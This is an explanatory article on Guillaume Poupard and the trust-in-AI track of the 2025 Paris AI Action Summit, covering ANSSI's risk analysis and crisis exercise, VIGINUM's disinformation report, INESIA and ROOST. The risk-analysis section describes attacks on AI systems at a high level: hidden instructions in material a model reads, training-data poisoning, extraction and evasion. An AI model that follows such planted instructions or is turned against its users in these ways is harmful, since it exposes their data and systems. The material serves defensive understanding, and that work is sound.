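# Guillaume Poupard and the trust in AI track of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

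## Who is Guillaume Poupard, and what was his role at the Paris summit?

Guillaume Poupard is a French engineer and cryptologist who ran ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, from 2014 to 2022. He later coordinated the preparatory work on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) for the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. At the time he was deputy chief executive of Docaposte, the digital subsidiary of the French postal group La Poste.

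The Paris summit was the third in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley Park summit was about the danger that the most advanced AI systems might pose. It led to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks from general-purpose AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In Seoul, a group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to publish and follow safety frameworks, which are rules a company sets itself for testing its models and holding them back if they prove too dangerous.

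France wanted a broader meeting, and its Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) page announced a gathering of heads of state, companies, researchers, non-governmental organisations and artists. The organisers expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from business and civil society. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* listed three aims: to give more people access to safe and independent AI, to reduce the energy that AI consumes, and to bring more countries into its governance. Safety had been the reason for the first summit, but in Paris it shared one of five working tracks with several other subjects, and critics later faulted the organisers for this.

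### How France prepared the summit

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, worked with five thematic envoys, one for each track.

| Track | Envoy | What the organisers wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Shared science, technical solutions and standards for safe and secure AI |
| Future of Work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to follow AI's effects on jobs and working conditions |
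| Public Interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for open data, open models and other common resources |
| Innovation and Culture | Roxanne Varza | Faster adoption of AI, with protection for copyright and cultural diversity |
| Global Governance | Henri Verdier | Better coordination among the many existing international initiatives |

Each envoy had a contact group of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners that met regularly from summer 2024. The five groups had more than 700 participants in total. A steering committee oversaw them, with representatives of about 40 countries and international institutions, as well as members from universities, business and civil society. The committee met five times and gave the groups general guidelines, and the groups were responsible for working out the summit's results. India was on the committee and in all five groups, and co-chaired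 the governance group.

Tisné's group had more than 200 members, and Verdier worked with 70 partners. Poupard's group brought together more than 20 states, the European Commission, the main international organisations in the field, about 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies.

The organisers' press kit says in one sentence that the envoys coordinate the groups and in another that they lead them. Either way, about a hundred organisations produced the results jointly, under guidelines from a higher committee. Poupard's title is therefore good evidence that he ran the trust track's process, but weak evidence that he wrote any particular document or decided to create any particular institution.

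### Safety and security

The organisers called his track "Trust in AI" on one page and "Trusted AI" on another, and wrote that "safety and security are central to trust". The words "safety" and "security" are easy to confuse in English, and even easier to confuse in French.

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from a malfunction, as when a medical system recommends a lethal dose. It may come from misuse, as when a criminal gets a model to write malicious software. It may also come from loss of control, when the people responsible for a system can no longer correct or stop it. AI security protects AI systems, their data and their users against deliberate attack. An attacker might slip false records into a model's training data, steal the model, or hide instructions in a web page so that an AI assistant that reads it sends the attacker its user's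 files.

French officials use *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security, but ordinary French does not follow this distinction (road safety is *sécurité routière*). The fields themselves also overlap. If someone steals a powerful model and uses it to plan an attack, the theft is a security failure and the resulting harm is a safety problem.

Security and AI safety still call for different ways of thinking. People who work in security assume an opponent and ask what that opponent could do. Much of AI safety concerns harm without an opponent, where a well-meaning developer builds a system that does something unintended. Poupard's entire public service career was in security.

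### Career

Poupard belongs to the class of 1992 at the École polytechnique, the French state's engineering school, and trained as an armaments engineer. According to his biography on Singapore International Cyber Week's *Speaker* page, he then completed a doctorate in cryptography under Jacques Stern at the École normale supérieure in Paris in 2000, and he also holds a university diploma in psychology.

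Poupard's first post was in the government's central directorate for information security, which became ANSSI in 2009. He rose to head its cryptology laboratory, then joined the Ministry of Defence in 2005, where he specialised in defence against cyberattacks. In 2010 he moved to the DGA, the state's arms procurement agency, to run its work on information security. While in that job, he told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, in 2013 that cyberdefence was not a new subject but was changing very fast.

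Poupard was director-general of ANSSI from 2014 until the end of 2022. The agency reports to the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security. When Docaposte (2022) announced his next job, it credited him with a key part in shaping France's cybersecurity strategy and in building up ANSSI, which by then employed more than 600 experts. Docaposte had reason to praise its new executive, but his eight years at the head of the agency suggest that successive governments were content with him.

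Poupard joined Docaposte as deputy chief executive on 1 January 2023, with a seat on the executive committee and the task of expanding the business abroad, starting in Europe. The company sells electronic signatures, online voting, digital archives and cloud hosting, and manages more than 45 million medical records. Its turnover in 2021 was €750 million. Its managers wanted it to become the leading provider of digital trust and security services in France and Europe by 2030. Poupard was therefore helping to run a company that sold digital trust services while he coordinated the summit's work on trust.

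Poupard and Bouverot continued to work together after the summit. On 12 June 2025 Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI and digital affairs, announced a new council to advise the government, with the two of them as co-chairs, according to ActuIA's *The National Council for AI and Digital Technology Takes Over from CNNum*. The council, known as CIANum, replaced an older digital policy body under a decree of 4 September 2025. It is independent and has 17 members, and its current term runs to 2027.

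In December 2025 the telecommunications company Orange named Poupard its Chief Trust Officer, effective 1 February 2026. TechAfrica News' *Guillaume Poupard Named Orange Chief Trust Officer* (2025) linked the appointment to the company's plans for trusted cloud and AI services. He reports to Orange's chief executive, Christel Heydemann, and is responsible for the group's strategy on trust and digital sovereignty, which is a country's ability to make its own choices about the technology it depends on.

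### What he has said about AI risk

Each of the five envoys signed a short statement in the press kit. In his one-sentence statement, Poupard wrote that the rapid development of AI raises concerns, so it is important to understand the risks and to build on science and expertise to offer "effective, accessible solutions that benefit everyone and protect ...". He was the only envoy to use the word "risks". De Courcelles, for comparison, wrote that AI could become an "incredible ally" for working people.

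It is hard to infer much about Poupard's views from one sentence. He ranked no dangers in it and proposed no rules, and almost anyone in the debate over AI safety could agree with it, except those who think the whole worry is nonsense. It does describe two steps in order, with experts first identifying the risks and somebody then building accessible remedies. The second step matters as much as the first, because a remedy that only the richest laboratories could afford would not be accessible in his sense.

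Poupard did not mention loss of control in his one-sentence statement in the AI Action Summit kit. The organisers did not mention it either in the unsigned text that follows, which covers cybersecurity, malicious use, manipulated information and discrimination. Neither text records his view of the problem, and omitting it from a single sentence does not prove that he dismisses it.

He also did not take a position there on regulating AI. He had been willing to ask for legislation on cybersecurity. On 8 March 2018, as head of ANSSI, he spoke to the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale about a military planning bill and said he hoped that one of its articles would complete the agency's arsenal against new threats. His support for that bill does not show whether he thinks AI developers need comparable laws.

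The 2018 hearing is more useful for showing how Poupard approached a subject. He began with the threats, then explained how France had organised itself to meet them, which he said was quite different from how its major allies had done so, and discussed the legal text last. He also started with threats in the 2020–2021 session, when a deputy at the Assemblée nationale asked him whether France had the money, technology and industry to count among the great digital powers. He replied that three types of threat forced the state to keep adapting how it defended itself, detected attacks and reacted to them. At an Assemblée nationale hearing on national resilience on 15 October 2021, he opened with cybersecurity and digital threats. Given these hearings, the sentence in the press kit looks like a security official's usual approach applied to a new technology.

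ANSSI took a similar line at the summit. Its press release *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), about the cybersecurity work it had presented within the trust track, called for assessing the risks objectively and using the opportunities. But Poupard had left the agency more than two years earlier, so this statement came from his successors.

### Trust and sovereignty

Poupard was talking about trust long before the summit. The press file for ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2016* (2017), to which he contributed an editorial, put the development of digital trust first among the agency's three priorities, ahead of national sovereignty and France's international standing. Its title described security as the *sine qua non* of a successful digital transition. The summit's organisers made much the same argument in 2025, when they called trust a prerequisite for AI in the public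 interest. In both arguments, protection makes wide use of the technology possible. That reasoning suits a country that has already decided to digitise or to adopt AI, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular system should be built at all.

The agency's idea of trust also had a practical side. In a 2020 joint interview with Poupard for ANSSI's *Papiers numériques*, Claire Landais, who headed the SGDSN, said her organisation often has to work in secret, whereas ANSSI has to be open because it has to train people, inform them and raise awareness. The accessible solutions Poupard later spoke of would come naturally to someone from an agency with that job.

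Poupard himself returned to the theme on 13 December 2022, in the announcement of his move to Docaposte. He said that digital technology that people can trust, that performs well and that respects "our values" was a major issue for citizens, public administrations and companies. He added that he had worked towards it within the state and was glad to continue in business. A job announcement calls for warm words, but these were consistent with his work over the previous eight years.

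His views on sovereignty are harder to establish because the fullest public accounts of them come from other people. The deputy who questioned him in 2020–2021 reminded him of an earlier hearing at which he had sorted countries into two circles. The first contained the few countries able to guarantee their own digital sovereignty: the United States, China, Russia and Israel. The second contained countries that place themselves under the protection of the first. Poupard had not listed France in the first circle, so the deputy asked whether it could join.

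CIANum took up digital sovereignty in 2026 in *Souveraineté numérique*, a report that Poupard and five others steered. In it, Bruyas, Colucci and colleagues argue that absolute sovereignty is an illusion, and that France should reduce its dependence and widen its freedom to choose rather than try to make everything itself. They estimate that France spends €150–180 billion a year on information technology, including some €50–70 billion on software and cloud services. In that category, dependence on foreign suppliers reaches 80 to 90 per cent, and American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google take most of the money. The six warn that American law can reach data held by American firms, that suppliers can raise prices at will, and that a foreign government can use the dependence as leverage.

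Their remedy is cooperation between the state, private companies and the "digital commons", which are software and data that a community maintains and anyone may use. They recommend a public fund for the most strategically important commons, a public label for approved products, and compulsory open standards in European public policy. This is much less stark than two circles of nations, because a country can be more or less sovereign depending on how easily it can change supplier or how well it protects sensitive data. Poupard may have changed his mind, or the difference may simply reflect the involvement of five other people, including the heads of a digital inclusion network and of the national mapping agency.

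The same caution applies to CIANum's *Note d'intention*, the council's statement of its plans for 2025 to 2027. The council's members want to balance the benefits of digital technology against its risks, which they list as cyberattacks, disinformation, violent speech online and market concentration. They give special priority to protecting children online. Poupard co-chairs the council, so he presumably doesn't object to any of this, but the text is collective, and it also doesn't mention loss of control.

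Poupard's employer, Orange, which he joined a year after the summit, has its own commercial interests in digital sovereignty. On 16 April 2026 Heydemann testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the published record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Christel Heydemann* (2026), she argues that sovereignty extends beyond the cloud to fibre, undersea cables and the other physical networks that carry the data, much of which Orange owns. She acknowledged that her company relies on American software from Oracle, Microsoft and others, and promoted two of Orange's responses: a cloud service with SecNumCloud certification, ANSSI's security standard for cloud providers, and Bleu, a joint venture with the consulting firm Capgemini that is meant to give French customers leading technology while shielding them from American law.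 She also objected to a draft European cybersecurity law that would, in her view, leave operators with too few equipment suppliers and no compensation for replacing their existing equipment.

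## What did the trust track set out to do, and what did it produce?

The organisers gave the trust track one page of the AI Action Summit press kit and built it around three "public goods": science, solutions and standards. Science meant a solid consensus among researchers about AI, which they said the Bletchley Park summit had begun to build. The Paris summit was to work on the other two, with solutions in the form of technical tools open to everyone, and standards that would keep countries from diverging and draw them towards high levels of safety and security.

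Some of the organisers' promises were firmer than others. They wrote that the summit's results would address AI's effect on cybersecurity and help identify and control the serious risks of malicious use. They promised several results on information manipulation, which would assess AI's real impact and show how AI could help. They said only that ethics and discrimination would "be discussed". They also planned to review the voluntary commitments AI companies had made in Seoul.

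All this fell to Poupard's contact group, which had little more than half a year for it. Standards alone usually take years to negotiate.

The trust track's results are hard to identify. In *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), France's foreign ministry counted about 60 results for the whole summit and sorted them under access to AI, sustainability and international governance. Trust is not one of the headings, so the count can't be used to tell how many results came from Poupard's group. Cybersecurity is the exception, because ANSSI wrote that it had presented its work within the track on "IA de confiance" (trustworthy AI).

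### ANSSI's risk analysis

In its press release of 12 February 2025, ANSSI listed three results: a risk analysis, a crisis exercise and a meeting of the heads of partner agencies. At the meeting, the agency heads reviewed current projects and renewed their commitment to trustworthy AI. The risk analysis and the crisis exercise produced much more written material.

The analysis is ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), which the agency presented on 7 February at the summit's scientific days. The French version, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), names five other French public bodies that worked on it: the data protection authority CNIL, the computing research institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, the digital regulation experts of PEReN and the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. Nineteen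 foreign agencies, two of them Dutch, co-signed the English version. They came from 18 countries, including Britain, Germany, Canada, India, South Korea and Singapore.

The United States is not listed, which is odd because the text builds on guidelines for secure AI development that the American agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued in November 2023. ANSSI did not explain the absence. It credited the text to institutions and named no individual authors.

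The paper covers only attacks on AI systems, which it defines as software that relies on a model built by statistical learning from data. It does not cover the use of AI by attackers or defenders. Its analysis includes the model and everything the model depends on, grouped into computing capacity, models with their software libraries, and data. Different suppliers often provide these, and some take security far more seriously than others.

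From there they described five risk scenarios:

- Attackers break into the servers that host or manage the AI system.
- They get in through a supplier, for example by tampering with an open-source library that developers build into many products.
- They use the AI system's connections to reach other systems, or the reverse. Hidden instructions in outside material that a language model reads belong here, and the danger grows if the model is connected to industrial machinery.
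- Staff trust the system too much, use chatbots their employer has not approved, or eventually lose the ability to do the work by hand.
- An attacker corrupts a training database, so that the model later gives wrong answers.

The analysis gives no probabilities or incident counts for any of these. ANSSI consulted public and private organisations with experience of AI, so the analysis is structured expert judgement rather than measurement.

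Much of the list is ordinary computer security. ANSSI said in its press release that AI systems are still software, and that ordinary attacks, such as hijacking an administrator's account or exploiting a hole in a component, remained the most credible threat to them. That ranking is ANSSI's own, not the shared view of the 18 countries. The 19 partners endorsed the milder claims that a break-in at the hosting infrastructure is "plausible and critical" and that corrupting training data takes significant effort.

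### Poisoning, extraction and evasion

Both texts also cover three kinds of attack peculiar to AI, and the press release has an example of each.

Poisoning means altering the training data or the model itself so that the system responds wrongly either to everything or to one chosen input. In a hypothetical example from ANSSI, an attacker tampers with the AI monitoring a secure warehouse's cameras so that it treats anyone wearing a certain colour as unsuspicious and raises no alarm when they walk in. The agency said this attack would be particularly complex and need a lot of preparation.

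Extraction means recovering confidential material, such as training data or the model's settings, from a trained AI system. In ANSSI's example of industrial espionage, an attacker gets a vaccine formula out of a drug company's AI system.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input but leaves the model intact. For example, a fraudster might adjust the details of a bank transfer until the bank's AI no longer classifies it as fraudulent. Checking the bank's system for tampering would not reveal the attack.

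ANSSI thought all three less credible in the near future than ordinary attacks. It was more worried about the aftermath, because the root cause of an AI system's strange behaviour is particularly hard to find, and an organisation may not know for a long time whether it has suffered an attack or an error. The agency therefore wanted organisations to design their systems to survive the prolonged loss of an AI component.

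The joint analysis recommends that organisations set an AI system's autonomy according to how critical its actions are, with a human approving decisions where necessary. They should also map the supply chain, cut connections that the task does not need, and monitor the system once it is running. A checklist at the end gives more specific steps, such as verifying model files before loading them and keeping a way to work without AI. For governments, the analysis recommends research on attacks against AI, security certification based on shared standards, and more contact between cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes, with a clear division of responsibilities.

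### The crisis exercise

ANSSI tested the analysis in an exercise on 11 February 2025, the summit's last day, at Campus Cyber, the French cybersecurity industry's shared hub near Paris. In its review, *AI & Cyber* (2025), ANSSI explained that AI experts and cybersecurity experts did not work together enough. The exercise was meant to get them talking, spread good practice for dealing with attacks on AI systems and explore how organisations could share information after a serious incident.

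The press release gives attendance as nearly 250 participants, while the later review lists 200 professionals and 50 facilitators and observers. The figures agree if the press release's total includes the facilitators and observers. The professionals represented 20 nationalities, and 70 companies took part.

This was a tabletop exercise, so nobody attacked a real system. The organisers spread the different specialists across several crisis rooms. Two facilitators ran each room, one an expert in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario in stages and asked the participants questions at each stage.

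In the first part, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model built for office work, and data leaked through a company's AI assistant. In the second, a state attacker poisoned an airport's video surveillance data, which compromised a critical control system. ANSSI classed both as attacks on the AI supply chain. The airport plot is essentially a larger version of the warehouse example, so half the scenario concerned an attack the agency considered improbable. That is defensible in an exercise, because people most need practice with situations they have never seen.

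There were 11 guiding questions. They ranged from how suppliers should tell customers about flaws to how an organisation chooses a model, what would alert it to an attack and what it would do first. (Two of the 11 open with the same question about adapting monitoring after a confirmed attack.)

ANSSI collected the participants' answers in an annex, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*. Suppliers fix ordinary software with a patch, but fixing the flaw in the office model might mean retraining it, which is expensive, and a new version could disrupt the adjustments that customers have made to their own copies. Participants suggested stronger filters around the model, a temporary replacement or a targeted change to its parameters. They also agreed that the first step after a break-in should be to disconnect the machine from the internet but leave the power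 on, because switching it off could destroy evidence. They complained that no standard security criteria existed for choosing a model.

ANSSI arranged the conclusions under four headings:

| Heading | What participants recommended |
|---|---|
| Governance | Vet models and suppliers, include AI in existing risk management, and settle who is responsible for what between supplier and customer |
| Protection | Try to break models before attackers do, start with a limited release, and guard training data and model parameters |
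| Defence | Watch for signs such as a drifting rate of false alarms, write security alerts that data scientists can understand, and keep records of a model's reasoning for investigators |
| Resilience | Prepare manual procedures for critical work, limit automatic decisions, and run further exercises |

The agency noted that these recommendations are not binding on the participants or the organisers. It published the scenario and materials in English for any organisation to reuse. It is unknown whether anyone handled a real incident better as a result.

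### How the threat judgement has aged

ANSSI's February 2025 ranking covered attacks on AI systems, whereas most of the alarming news in 2026 was about attacks that use AI.

The ranking has held up fairly well for attacks against AI systems. A year after the summit, ANSSI reported in *L’IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) that it knew of no incident in which anyone had poisoned a generative model. The real cases it described were ordinary. Criminals used password-stealing software to steal more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2022 and 2023, and Samsung employees gave away semiconductor secrets by typing them into the chatbot.

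There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. ANSSI had warned that the cause of an AI system's misbehaviour is hard to find, so a successful poisoning could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. The agency also cited work by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison a generative model, however much other data it learned from. That finding concerns language models rather than warehouse cameras, but it suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to be a very patient spy.

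By May 2026 the agency's head, Vincent Strubel, was putting more emphasis on how AI differs from conventional software. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026), he told the defence committee that AI does not come with the same security guarantees. He said that if everyone rushes to adopt the same few models, they could create a monoculture, in which a single weakness exposes large parts of the digital world at once.

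Attacks that use AI developed much faster. In February 2026 ANSSI still knew of no such attack on a French target, and of no AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack alone, though it had repeatedly found malicious websites that looked AI-generated. In April the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), which Poupard co-chairs, published a short note, *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), in response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. The note observed that reactions had ranged from panic to denial. Strubel told the deputies in May to expect a significant rise in incidents, though he thought AI was accelerating existing trends rather than breaking with them.

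The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, concluded in November that AI was speeding up attacks and leaving less time to respond, as reported in Euronews' *L’IA accélère les cyberattaques et réduit le temps de réponse, selon ENISA* (2026). Later that month, Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) described a tool that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. Microsoft's analysts had found state-linked groups and criminals using the tool for real intrusions, in some cases gaining privileged access less than three hours after picking a target. Attackers reportedly also used it against the European Commission.

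None of this refutes the 2025 ranking, because the paper deliberately excluded AI-assisted attacks. It did warn in passing that generative AI could make large, cheap attacks possible at every stage. If anything, Artex supports ANSSI's advice to get the basics right. The tool automates network reconnaissance, password attacks and the search for software flaws, all of which work as well against a server hosting an AI model as against any other. But defenders now have hours where they might once have had days, so a human-run crisis room of the kind ANSSI rehearsed may assemble too late.

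### Information manipulation

The main result on this subject is *Défis et opportunités de l’intelligence artificielle dans la lutte contre les manipulations*, a report by VIGINUM, the French government service that detects foreign interference online. It includes contributions from the EU's diplomatic service, government bodies in Sweden, Canada and Britain, and the fact-checking organisations Lupa in Brazil and Full Fact in Britain.

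It probably belonged to the trust track. ANSSI's 2026 threat summary links it to the summit, which the summary misdates to 2024, but doesn't name a track. Its contents fit the organisers' promise on the trust page to assess AI's real impact and its uses for defence. But elsewhere in the AI Action Summit kit, the organisers welcomed shared tools against disinformation as part of their plans for culture and the media. The culture minister, Rachida Dati, also spoke at an event on information integrity that VIGINUM and the OECD held on 11 February. Much of her speech, as published by the Ministère de la Culture, was about the news media's own demands, including fair payment for journalism that AI companies use.

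VIGINUM concluded that AI had so far brought an "evolution" in information manipulation, not a "revolution". Propagandists could produce more, in more languages and at lower cost, but they were mostly doing what they had done before, and they still had to find an audience. Around the Paris Olympics, for instance, a network that VIGINUM links to the pro-Beijing operation Spamouflage posted large numbers of messages that AI had very probably written. Hardly anyone engaged with them because the fake accounts had few followers.

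Other cases were nastier. A fake video made a real France 24 journalist appear to report a Ukrainian plot to assassinate President Macron. In Moldova in 2024, a Telegram chatbot offered people money to persuade others to vote against joining the EU. In Canada, deepfakes were used to accuse dozens of members of parliament of crimes and ethical breaches, although Canadian officials thought the effect on the targets was probably small.

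VIGINUM delivered only part of the assessment of real impact that the organisers had promised. It acknowledged that researchers have no agreed way of measuring how a campaign affects people's opinions. Views and likes measure how far a message travelled but are very little evidence of whether anyone believed it. VIGINUM therefore offered its conclusions as working hypotheses. In the longer term, it worried that people would come to doubt everything, true or false, which would help liars.

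There was more progress on the other half of the promise. VIGINUM said its data team uses AI to sort posts by topic, spot duplicated or reworded messages and detect automated accounts, and it planned to release free software for the first time in 2025. Anne-Sophie Dhiver of VIGINUM said in an interview published by Vie publique that the service had begun giving civil society tools at the summit and would build on that work during the year.

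### Reliability, standards and ethics

The cybersecurity work barely covers the harm an AI system can do without an attacker. The joint analysis has a scenario called "Malfunction in AI system responses", but the malfunction is caused by someone who has corrupted the training data. Ordinary unreliability comes up mainly in an aside that human approval also helps with problems such as hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. The checklist adds continuous checks on accuracy.

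As a cybersecurity agency, ANSSI understandably writes about cybersecurity, but security problems with AI are hard to separate from the mistakes models make. Its 2026 summary described how AI models invent the names of software packages that do not exist, and how attackers exploit this by publishing malicious packages under those names and waiting for somebody to install them.

On common standards, the analysis recommended that governments support certification, and participants in the exercise made the same recommendation, pointing to the standards that the EU's AI Act calls for. Neither the analysis nor the exercise produced any standards. ANSSI's list contains no result on ethics or discrimination, and the foreign ministry's memo mentions none, though it describes only a handful of the 60.

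VIGINUM's software is one small example of the open technical solutions. The larger candidates are ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open-source tools for online safety, and INESIA, a new French institute that tests AI systems.

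## What are INESIA and ROOST, and what have they done since?

INESIA, which is public, started on 31 January 2025, and ROOST, which is private, followed on 10 February, the first day of the summit. INESIA has a clear link to the trust track, while ROOST's is much looser.

### Where INESIA came from

Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, announced INESIA. She said it would help people understand AI models and use AI "in confidence", Indiplomacy reported. The government called the institute "a first in Europe" in the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, so the claim can only be true if "Europe" means the European Union.

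The institute's job is to bring together the main French specialists already working in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025). Its four members are ANSSI, Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and the digital regulation unit PEReN. The SGDSN and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, the DGE, steer it together.

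The four had begun working together well before the announcement. Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI programme, said in an interview for Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that Inria had been working with the other three on AI evaluation and risk for more than a year. The work therefore began by early 2024, months before Poupard's contact group first met.

Le Voyer placed INESIA's early work within the summit's trust track. He named two contributions, a report on AI's cybersecurity risks (evidently the risk analysis that ANSSI presented) and a public ranking of language models in French. So the track gave the institute a place to present itself and used its members' work. But neither Le Voyer nor LNE, in its own account of the launch, credited Poupard with the idea for the institute, and the dates suggest that the plan was already under way when he arrived.

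### A partnership of existing bodies

Le Voyer acknowledged that INESIA has no legal personality and that the government created no new entity. A body without legal personality cannot hire people, sign contracts or go to court in its own name, so one of its members or the state has to do these things.

INESIA has no legal personality separate from the state's, but neither does ANSSI, which had 696 staff at the end of 2024, according to the SGDSN's *Rapport d’activité 2024*. It matters more that INESIA is not a new organisation and depends on people employed by its members, which have other work to do. Neither Le Voyer nor LNE gave a budget or a headcount when they described the launch, although LNE (2025) mentioned support from France 2030, the state's investment plan.

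One advantage of the arrangement is that its members already had relevant expertise. LNE had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotic systems. ANSSI knows how attackers break into computer systems. Inria leads the research and can involve university scientists from across the country. PEReN knows how to examine large online companies' algorithms for regulators, and already worked with Inria's RegalIA project, which studies how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers.

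The drawback is competition for the same experts. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (August 2026) reported that ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products and systems containing AI, and had put out a tender for a second opinion on how it planned to approach future evaluations. Asking outsiders to check a method before relying on it is good practice, but the tender also suggests that ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, was still unsure of its method a year and a half after INESIA's launch.

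The two bodies in charge of INESIA also have different priorities. The SGDSN looks after national security, and the DGE looks after French business. They should usually want the same thing, but a bad test result for a promising French model would be useful to the SGDSN and unwelcome to the DGE. Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, Karteek Alahari, described his institute in the same interview as a "neutral actor" that should work with everyone on the security and understanding of AI models. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that Inria might favour one company over another, but it doesn't settle whether the institute could publish something its own ministries disliked.

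France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the country's AI policy in *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It judged the progress on trust in AI significant and found several examples of successful coordination, but it also found that governance had remained complex and that most schemes had been slow to start. By 30 June 2025 the state had used only 35 per cent of the money set aside for 2023 to 2025. The auditors did their main investigation between March and May 2025, when INESIA was a few months old, so their findings describe the conditions in which the institute had to work, not the institute itself. A body with four members and two supervisors does little to reduce the complexity they found.

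### What INESIA is supposed to test

LNE listed three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Its role in supporting regulation distinguishes INESIA from many of its foreign counterparts.

Le Voyer called INESIA's work within the framework of the EU's AI Act a "major difference". The British institute was set up to study the most advanced models, while INESIA's remit covers any AI system that the Act regulates, including simple ones. Software that sorts job applications, for instance, may be far too simple to help anyone build a weapon, but it can reject people unfairly, and the Act treats it as high-risk.

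Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. Before an engineer can test a product against a legal requirement such as robustness, somebody has to decide what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as a good score. Le Voyer said INESIA would provide metrics, methods and test protocols for this whole field. It would support the regulator but would not be a regulator itself.

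This broad remit makes sense because most people will meet an ordinary AI system at work or in a public office long before they meet a dangerous frontier model, and companies need to know what the law expects. The drawback is that the same experts have to cover everything from recruitment software to models that can find security holes by themselves. Those advanced models change fastest and need the most specialised tests, so they could easily get too little attention.

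### The work so far

Le Voyer announced the French-language ranking as a joint project of Inria, LNE, the government's AI coordination team, the public supercomputing body GENCI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Each model answers the same sets of questions, the organisers score the answers, and the results appear in a public table. One set draws on questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam.

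This fills a gap, because developers test their models mostly in English, and a model that does well in English may do worse in French. But it has two limits as evidence about trust. Old exam papers are easy to find online, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training, and its high score would then partly reflect memory. The *baccalauréat* also measures only ability, so a model could get top marks in philosophy and still help a criminal write malicious software.

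The research programme took longer. Le Voyer had said in early 2025 that one of INESIA's missions was to consolidate a programme led by Inria, as part of Inria's role in organising national research on digital technology. On 22 September 2026, Inria announced a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) by LaLIST, a research news service. LaLIST did not mention INESIA, but the programme's subject and leader match Le Voyer's description. The programme is also part of France 2030, which LNE named as a supporter of INESIA.

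If this is the same programme, it arrived almost 20 months after the institute's launch. Alahari had said in the interview that new models come out every month. The sum is also fairly small compared with the €1.1 billion the state planned to spend on its AI strategy from 2023 to 2025, according to the Cour des comptes, although the two figures cover different years.

By the end of 2026 the government was giving the institute more prominence. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reported on 7 December that France, far behind the United States and China in building AI models, was trying to gain influence in AI security by promoting the expertise of its "national monitoring institute", which had published new work that day. The description fits INESIA, and the article's photograph shows Nicolas Roche, who heads the SGDSN.

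### The network of institutes

INESIA also represents France in an international network of AI safety institutes. LNE counted ten institutes in February 2025, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya.

Le Voyer said the members run joint experiments in several countries, share their evaluation methods, apply the same benchmarks to a set of models and interpret the results together. He gave bias as an example of why it helps to involve several cultures. A stereotype that any French reader would notice might mean nothing to a tester in Singapore, and vice versa. Testing in several languages also helps, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will sometimes answer it in another language.

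Joint testing also shows how much a result depends on the tester. If two institutes ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, the cause may be a translation, a setting or a marker's judgement. It is better for the institutes to find this out together before a government bases a decision on the score.

The members have since renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". France had less to change than most, because INESIA's full French name already used *évaluation* and *sécurité* (security) rather than *sûreté* (safety).

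### ROOST and the problem it addresses

ROOST began at Columbia University in New York, where the Institute of Global Politics incubated it. ROOST's president, Camille François, teaches at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, according to the university's *New SIPA Initiative Will Expand Access to AI Safety Tools* (2025).

Any service that lets people post messages or pictures will eventually have to deal with abuse, fraud and sexual images of children. Large companies have built their own software for this and employ teams to run it. Mozilla's *ROOST* said that many start-ups, nonprofits and governments lack even basic tools, which puts their users at risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* summarised an op-ed in which Fatima Faisal Khan argued that ready-made software saves each safety team from building the same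 tools from scratch.

The timing of ROOST's launch also helped. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* contrasted the launch with a retreat by the big platforms, citing Meta's decision to stop using some automated systems that had detected harassment and misinformation.

ROOST (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Knight Foundation among its founding partners. Platformer reported initial funding of $27 million on launch day, and Columbia SIPA (2025) reported more than $28 million a week later.

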